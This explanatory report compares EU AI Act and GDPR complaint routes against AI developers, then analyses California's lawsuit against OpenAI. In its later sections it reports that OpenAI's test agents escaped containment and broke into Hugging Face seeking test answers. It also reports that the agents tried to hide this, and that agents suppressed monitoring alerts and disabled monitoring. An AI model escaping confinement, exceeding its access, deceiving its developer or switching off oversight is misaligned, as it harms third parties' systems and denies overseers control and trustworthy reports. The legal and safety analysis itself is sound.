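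Two further powers could matter to people with an ethical complaint. The authority can overrule a developer's declaration that its system is not high-risk despite serving a listed use, and can fine a developer who made the declaration to avoid the rules. It can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. So a company can't defend itself merely by showing that it completed the required paperwork, as it might with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

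Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For large companies, the higher figure applies. The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. The AI Office's fines go into the EU budget, and the complainant receives nothing.

A developer can avoid a finding against it by offering commitments, which the AI Office may make binding. This could fix the problem faster than a long dispute over a fine. The AI Office must publish these decisions and name the parties, so outsiders could at least check whether the developer kept its commitments.

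### A rejected applicant under the AI Act

Suppose Nadia, an accountant in Dublin with a degree from Cairo, applies for a job at a haulage company. The company uses another firm's screening software to rank 300 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 30 applications. Nadia receives a rejection at 11 p.m., six minutes after applying. She suspects that the software marks down degrees from outside Europe.

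If Nadia complains under the AI Act in December 2026, the authority will have almost nothing to check, because the duties to examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and tell applicants about the software do not apply yet. Since July the Act has let companies process data on ethnic origin when they strictly need it to find and correct bias, but it does not require them to look for bias. She would have a much stronger complaint if the software had scored her emotions in a video interview. The Act already bans that in the workplace, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment.

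Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a start date of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus did not change. But the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk start only in December 2027, so the haulage company could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until then. Nobody seems to have tested that argument in court, but Nadia would be unwise to rely on winning it.

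If the tool was new or had been significantly changed, she could demand an explanation in 2028, and the authority could inspect the developer's bias checks. If the developer had launched it in 2026 and not changed its design, the exemption for older systems would probably cover both the developer and the haulage company, because the Act's term "operators" includes deployers.

### The same applicant under the GDPR

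The GDPR already applies, however old the software is. Nadia begins by writing to the haulage company, which decided to use the software on her data. She requests a copy of her data and asks whether the company made an automated decision about her and, if so, what logic was involved. The company must answer within one month, but can take two more if the request is complex. If she writes on 7 December, it must answer by early March even with the extension.

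Whether Nadia can learn the logic behind the decision depends on how much a human took part in it. The GDPR's special rules cover decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody read Nadia's application, so the decision on it probably qualifies. Her case would be less clear if a recruiter had glanced at the application, though the CJEU ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids most of this dispute because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the software's output.

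Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the haulage company would have to give her an explanation she can understand. It might reply that her degree lowered her score by 20 points and that she missed the top 30 by 12 points. That reply would be strong evidence for a discrimination claim. She could also demand that a human review the decision.

If the company ignores her, she can complain to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which can order the company to answer her, restrict its use of the software, or fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. She can also take the company to court directly and claim compensation, but she has to prove actual damage, and it's hard to prove that a fair ranking would have got her the job.

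The GDPR is less useful for showing a pattern, because it entitles Nadia only to her own data, not to the other 299 applicants' data. It is also harder for campaign groups to use, since a non-profit normally needs permission from someone whose data is at issue, although countries may let such groups act without it.

### What each law owes the complainant

| | AI Act complaint | GDPR complaint |
|---|---|---|
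| Who may complain | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | A person whose own data is at issue, or a group acting for them |
| Acknowledgement | Not in the Act; the AI Office's tool gives a reference number | No separate duty, but the authority must report progress or an outcome |
| Decision | None; the authority takes the complaint into account | The authority must investigate as far as appropriate and report the outcome |
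| Deadline | None | Three months for news of progress or an outcome; none for the final decision |
| Court | The Act gives no right to sue the authority for inaction, though national law might | The complainant can sue the authority over its silence or its decision, and can sue the company |
| Explanation from the company | Its main reasons and the system's role, for listed high-risk systems | The logic involved, for solely automated decisions |

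The AI Act lets more people complain than data protection law does, but gives them fewer guarantees. The European Commission's *Recital 170*, in the Act's preamble, justifies this by stating that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whom AI harms. Nadia does have such remedies under the GDPR and equality law. They are less useful when nobody's data or job application is at issue, such as when a researcher finds that a developer has skipped a required safety assessment.

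Approved consumer organisations can also go to court, because the AI Act is on the list of EU laws they can enforce on behalf of a group of consumers. They can seek an order to stop a breach and, in some cases, compensation. A case about a shopping assistant or a companion chatbot would fit this route, but one about job applicants probably would not, because applicants aren't acting as consumers.

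The GDPR's three-month rule also doesn't require a decision. An authority can meet it by writing that it is still investigating, and can write the same thing three months later. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will limit this in cross-border cases by normally giving the authority in charge 12 to 15 months to propose a decision, with extensions for complex cases.

### noyb's complaints about ChatGPT

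noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has tested the GDPR route against false statements by a chatbot. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. He had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct it. The company could block answers to certain prompts, but only by blocking everything else about him as well. noyb argued that this broke the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and that OpenAI had also failed to tell him what data it held about him.

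The complaint moved to Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission (DPC) received the file in September 2024. Under the GDPR, the authority where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border complaints, and OpenAI had made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users two months before noyb filed. In March 2025, the DPC said it was still handling the complaint.

That month noyb filed a far more serious complaint in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It also gave his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, so someone who knew the family could have believed the answer. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false statement, adjust its model and pay a fine. Hoping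 to keep the case in Norway, noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, which it considered responsible for the product.

OpenAI said the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since added web search, which made answers about people more accurate, and was still researching ways to reduce errors. noyb accepted that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer, but argued that the false information might remain inside the model.

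Mistakes in a language model's answers are technically hard for OpenAI to correct because the model generates each answer from patterns spread across billions of numbers, with no single entry to edit as there is for a date of birth in a bank's records. But the GDPR makes no exception for data that is hard to correct, and OpenAI chose to offer a product that answers questions about named people. A reliable block on the false story would probably achieve most of what Holmen needs, even if nobody can prove that the story is gone from the model. The public figure's case is harder to solve that way, since blocking every answer about a politician or an author would also deprive users of accurate information.

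### Italy's case against OpenAI

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster and did not wait for an individual complaint to be processed. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users. The Garante then listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April. By then, OpenAI had published more information about how it used personal data, added a form for people who did not want their data used for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It also let people ask it to erase false information, but told the Garante that correcting it was technically impossible for the time being, the same answer noyb received a year later.

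In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a proper legal basis, had not been open enough with people about it, had failed to report the March 2023 leak and had no adequate age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate, said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned, and appealed. The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

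OpenAI made its April 2023 changes almost three years before that ruling, and not because of the fine. It made them because it had lost a whole national market, a measure that a regulator could impose within days and lift within weeks. The Garante would find it harder to do this again because the Irish DPC, to which it sent its file, now leads on OpenAI's processing of Europeans' data, and other authorities can normally act on their own only in urgent cases.

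### The AI Office's draft procedure

The Omnibus gives the AI Office stronger powers than most national regulators have. When it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can ask for information informally or demand it by a binding decision. It can also order access to an AI system, enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices. If it still believes the company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings before it can adopt a decision with orders and fines.

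On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft of the detailed rules and invited comments until 9 November. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The draft covers how companies see the evidence against them, how the Commission protects business secrets, and how long it has to impose and collect fines.

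The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If a developer's breach ends on 1 March 2027, the Commission could fine it until 1 March 2032. If the AI Office takes one of these steps on 1 February 2030, the deadline moves to 1 February 2035. Another step in 2034 would extend it to 2039, but the ten-year limit sets the final deadline at 1 March 2037. This gives a small office time for a difficult case but removes much of the pressure to finish it, so a person who complained in 2027 could wait a decade without the office missing a deadline.

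Companies would see the Commission's file mainly through outside advisers, as they do under the parallel rules for general-purpose models that the Commission adopted in July. Those rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), give the company the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings with secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read nearly the whole file unredacted, but may not share its contents with the company.

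The July rules also let the Commission demand the same access that a developer's own employees have, including to a model's weights (its internal parameters) and source code. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the Commission looked at. Outside evaluators of frontier models usually get far less access. The developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, up from 14 in the March draft described in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

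Complainants have fewer rights in these proceedings. Under the July rules, only a company that builds on someone else's model can give its views before the Commission closes a case that began with its complaint. Complainants have no right to see the file, and anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the accused company may get access to them. If the Commission rejects a confidentiality claim, it can announce that it will disclose the material unless it receives an objection within a week. A campaign group with two part-time staff may find that deadline much harder to meet than a large company with lawyers.

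The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, broadly supports the October draft's limitation periods and safeguards for access to the file in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It asks for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties on time limits. The first request matters more for outside challengers, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a chatbot may hesitate to send the Commission evidence if the developer's advisers can read it and the developer can close the researcher's account.

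### Should a regulator have to answer?

Regulators have good reasons to choose their own cases. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that overseeing AI systems that act on their own takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments are struggling to provide. It adds that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay action. An authority that must investigate complaints in the order they arrive may spend a year on trivial ones while a system that harms thousands goes unexamined. People who don't know that an algorithm judged them also won't complain about it. The Garante's order of March 2023 is an example of what a regulator can do when it chooses its own case.

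Even data protection authorities have some of this freedom. In September 2024 the CJEU ruled, in a case about a German savings bank, that an authority need not fine a company or order changes if the company has already dealt with the breach. But in January 2025 it ruled that an authority could not refuse an Austrian man's complaints just because he had sent 77 of them in about 20 months. The authority would have to show that he was abusing the system.

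Complainants should get an answer because they need one to decide what to do next. If the AI Office never replies, Nadia can't tell whether her evidence was too weak, whether she wrote to the wrong office or whether nobody read her complaint. She can't improve it, take it elsewhere or ask a court to review it. Silence also hides regulators' failures, such as New York's lost complaints about hiring tools and the unheeded warnings about the Dutch student-grant checks.

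An authority can answer a complaint without investigating it. Suppose it receives 2,000 complaints a year and can investigate 20. If a short, reasoned reply takes half a day, replying to all of them takes 1,000 working days a year, or between four and five full-time staff. That is a heavy workload for a small authority, and AI tools that write complaints in seconds could multiply it. Standard replies to near-identical complaints would reduce it. If complainants could also challenge each reply in court, the workload would grow again, and the authority's lawyers might end up setting its priorities.

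When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a company, the Office must already reply within four months, either saying that it intends to act or explaining why it won't. If it acts, it must also report major developments and the outcome. If the AI Office had to give ordinary complainants the same answer within four months, it could still choose its investigations, and Nadia would know in time whether she needs to go somewhere else.

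## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its safety promises

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it misled the public about how safely it tests its AI models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Bonta compares what OpenAI promised about its testing with what it later admitted to his investigators. OpenAI says he is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has, and no court has ruled on his claims.

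California also has a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking that law, but no enforcement appears to have followed. The title page of Bonta's complaint cites two older laws instead.

### Promises that the law can enforce

Consumer law can punish a company for misleading the public even about things it wasn't required to disclose. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). To prove that a statement was fraudulent, the attorney general has to show that it was likely to deceive people, but not that the company intended to deceive them or that anyone lost money. Members of the public can sue over a practice under the same law only if they lost money or property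 because of it.

A court will probably treat a developer's statement that it takes safety seriously as sales talk, but a statement that staff watch every test of a new model is false if even one test goes unwatched.

SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest developers to make promises. It took effect in January 2026 and applies in full to companies that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's safeguards and how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than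 $1 billion in property damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It can change the framework but must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

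| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Mainly large developers of frontier models | Any business |
| What a challenger can point to | A broken framework, a missing document, an unreported incident, or a false statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | Any unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation |
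| Who may sue | The attorney general only | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property |
| Order to change the practice | Not mentioned | Yes |

For a company with just enough revenue to come under SB 53, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier version of the bill would also have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety plans, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The enacted law doesn't require these audits, and California's new auditor laws don't require any company to have an audit either. Outsiders who want to check a company's safety plan therefore have to rely on what the company publishes and what its employees reveal.

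### How the public and employees can report concerns

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must give both developers and the public a way to report a "critical safety incident". Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Zofia's evidence that a chatbot gives worse advice in Polish clearly would not qualify.

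The office must review developers' reports, but it doesn't have to review reports from the public or reply to anyone. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary without names.

A complaint that a company ignored its own framework should go to the attorney general, because it is not an incident report. SB 53 does not require him to investigate or answer it.

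Employees have stronger rights if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The late amendments removed these protections for contractors. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

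SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people employees can safely report to. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them was the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, which were helping to review the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Other laws may protect them, depending on what they shared, but an employee in the same position would be safer writing to Bonta.

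### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. For such models, the framework calls for safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

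OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It considers the extra safeguards necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it was relying on substitute tests because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

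Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced a decision since.

The public evidence does not show who was right. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. If a court agreed with The Midas Project about the wording, OpenAI could be liable even if its own reading was sincere. Only the attorney general can ask a court to decide that, so a group that can't persuade him to sue has no way to get a ruling.

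### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. The agents should have been confined to OpenAI's research environment. Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, data or applications.

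Hugging Face discovered the attack and told OpenAI, which said it had not known until then that it had lost control of the agents. Hugging Face's warning worked like a flaw report, except that this time the developer had strong reasons to answer.

California's law on frontier models did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A prosecutor might have invoked the law's category for models that deceive their developer, since the agents reportedly tried to hide what they had done, but would have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Legislators had limited some of the other categories to incidents that cause actual harm, in the same late round of amendments that cut the penalty.

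A month after the announcement, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before, to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might want to prevent a catastrophe but could also gain from a rule that burdened its competitors. Both may be true, but the proposal would close a real gap whatever its motive.

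On 26 August OpenAI published a report acknowledging that the test models had compromised part of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. It said it was isolating its tests better, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. It then found more cases. By 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations, including some whose security its models had bypassed and some whose online services they might have disrupted.

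### From investigation to lawsuit

Other states wrote to OpenAI about the incident first, in a 4 August letter from Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) drafted the letter. According to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, the attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records and said the publicly reported facts could support claims under state law.

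Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His office had already spent about a year and a half examining OpenAI's plans to restructure itself, and in October 2025 he said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

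He sued 47 days after the subpoena, in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group. The lawsuit makes two legal claims:

- **Unfair competition.** Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite signs that its safeguards were too weak. He says that it ignored or missed warnings in the weeks before the attack.
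- **Public nuisance.** This is an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, including those that run power grids and hospitals.

Public nuisance claims more often concern harms such as a polluted river, but California courts have also applied the idea to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. Bonta still has to persuade a court that experiments on a company's own computers can count as a public nuisance. The claim depends heavily on how likely another escape is, so the other incidents matter as much as the attack on Hugging Face.

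He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers unlawful and remove the danger to the public. He also asks for civil penalties, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a million people who read a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion, although a judge would be unlikely to go that far. As with Meta's housing advertisements, the order to change the company's practices may matter more than the money.

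### More than 80 incidents, or 27

According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and count the same thing, OpenAI had disclosed roughly a third of the incidents.

They may not count the same thing. An agent that entered another part of OpenAI's own network could count as a loss of control without affecting anyone outside the company, and OpenAI says that most of the cases it has found had low severity and little or no impact. The figure of 100 notified organisations does not show how many incidents there were, since one incident can affect several organisations. To show that the gap misled people, Bonta would probably need evidence that OpenAI presented its 27 disclosures as a complete account, or that the missing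 incidents would have changed how people understood its assurances.

OpenAI has not conceded either legal claim. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He also said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort since July to understand the problem. It had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

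He has a point about the other developers. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites BBC reporting that Anthropic, Meta and Google have said their models carried out similar attacks. If escapes are hard for any developer to prevent, a court may hesitate to call OpenAI's testing unreasonable. An order against OpenAI would also leave the others free to continue. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating several developers, which may be a better way to tackle an industry-wide problem. But the defence is weaker against the first claim, that OpenAI misled people, because that depends on what OpenAI told them. A competitor with the same failures could be innocent of this if it had described its testing accurately.

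The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. Forty-seven days is a short time to gather records of dozens of incidents, so a thin first response does not prove obstruction. Repeated refusals would be much harder to excuse, but the correspondence that would show which side is right is not public.

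### What a subpoena can uncover

Bonta needed a subpoena, a demand for records or testimony that a court can enforce, because he could have learned little from an outside test. A researcher with a ChatGPT account can examine the models OpenAI has released, with their usual safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, and Bonta says OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some of those safeguards during experiments.

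Hugging Face had far better evidence than most outsiders because the agents had attacked its own servers. It could establish what they took and when, but not whether OpenAI's monitors had raised an alarm, who had read it, or how many other organisations had been attacked too. Those facts are in OpenAI's records, and they matter most to a claim about misleading promises. If OpenAI said it monitored its tests constantly, a log of unopened alerts would be the best evidence against that statement.

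Bonta does not seem to have received such logs. The figure of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, and Bonta's office apparently could not check it. Still, a company risks more by misleading an investigator than by leaving something out of a blog post, which may be why OpenAI gave investigators a higher number than it gave the public. The lawsuit now gives Bonta the right to discovery, which may get him the logs.

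The public learns much less than the investigators do. It heard about the 80 incidents only because Bonta put them in a complaint. If he had settled quietly or decided the evidence was too weak, the figure might have stayed confidential. An outside researcher can publish a small test the week it is run, while an attorney general may hold much better evidence for months.

### How a testing accident concerns ChatGPT's users

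OpenAI had not sold the models that attacked Hugging Face, and it says the July incident did not affect its customers' data or its services. The lawsuit therefore applies to the company's deployed products mainly because of what OpenAI told their users.

A false claim about a product can be grounds for a lawsuit even if the product works. In 2011 California's Supreme Court let customers sue the lock maker Kwikset over "Made in U.S.A." labels on locks with foreign parts, although there was nothing wrong with the locks. Some people care where a product comes from and will pay more for it. A hospital might choose ChatGPT because OpenAI says it tests its models securely. If that were untrue, the hospital would have reason to feel cheated, even if the chatbot had never given it a wrong answer. Bonta would have a stronger case if he could show that OpenAI's assurances reached customers and mattered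 to them.

Other states have used consumer law against the chatbot itself. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The complaint from the Florida Attorney General's Office also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, according to PPC Land (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over allegations that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product and will keep improving it. These states can test ChatGPT and compare its answers with OpenAI's promises, which California cannot do with the agents in its lawsuit.

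### Will companies promise less?

If companies can be sued over their safety promises, they have a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. Suppose one developer promises that a person will review every monitoring alert within an hour, but the review takes three hours. A competitor promises "appropriate monitoring" and takes three days. The first developer has broken its promise and the competitor arguably hasn't, although its monitoring is far worse. OpenAI similarly had a defence in its dispute with The Midas Project because the wording of its framework was unclear.

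Disclosure carries a similar risk, because a developer that looks for safety problems and publishes what it finds gives a plaintiff more to quote. In his complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He also cites a report OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

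SB 53 limits this effect only slightly. A large developer must have a framework, and if it materially weakens that framework, it must publish and explain the change, which groups like The Midas Project can then criticise. But the developer still decides how demanding the framework is. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it.

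Fixed legal duties would not discourage promises in this way, because a company can't escape them by saying less. OpenAI has proposed one such duty, which would require developers to monitor models during training. Bonta's nuisance claim would have a similar effect if it succeeds, because it concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created rather than the company's statements about that danger. If the court rejects the claim, Bonta would have much less basis for suing a developer that had the same accident but had promised nothing about its testing.
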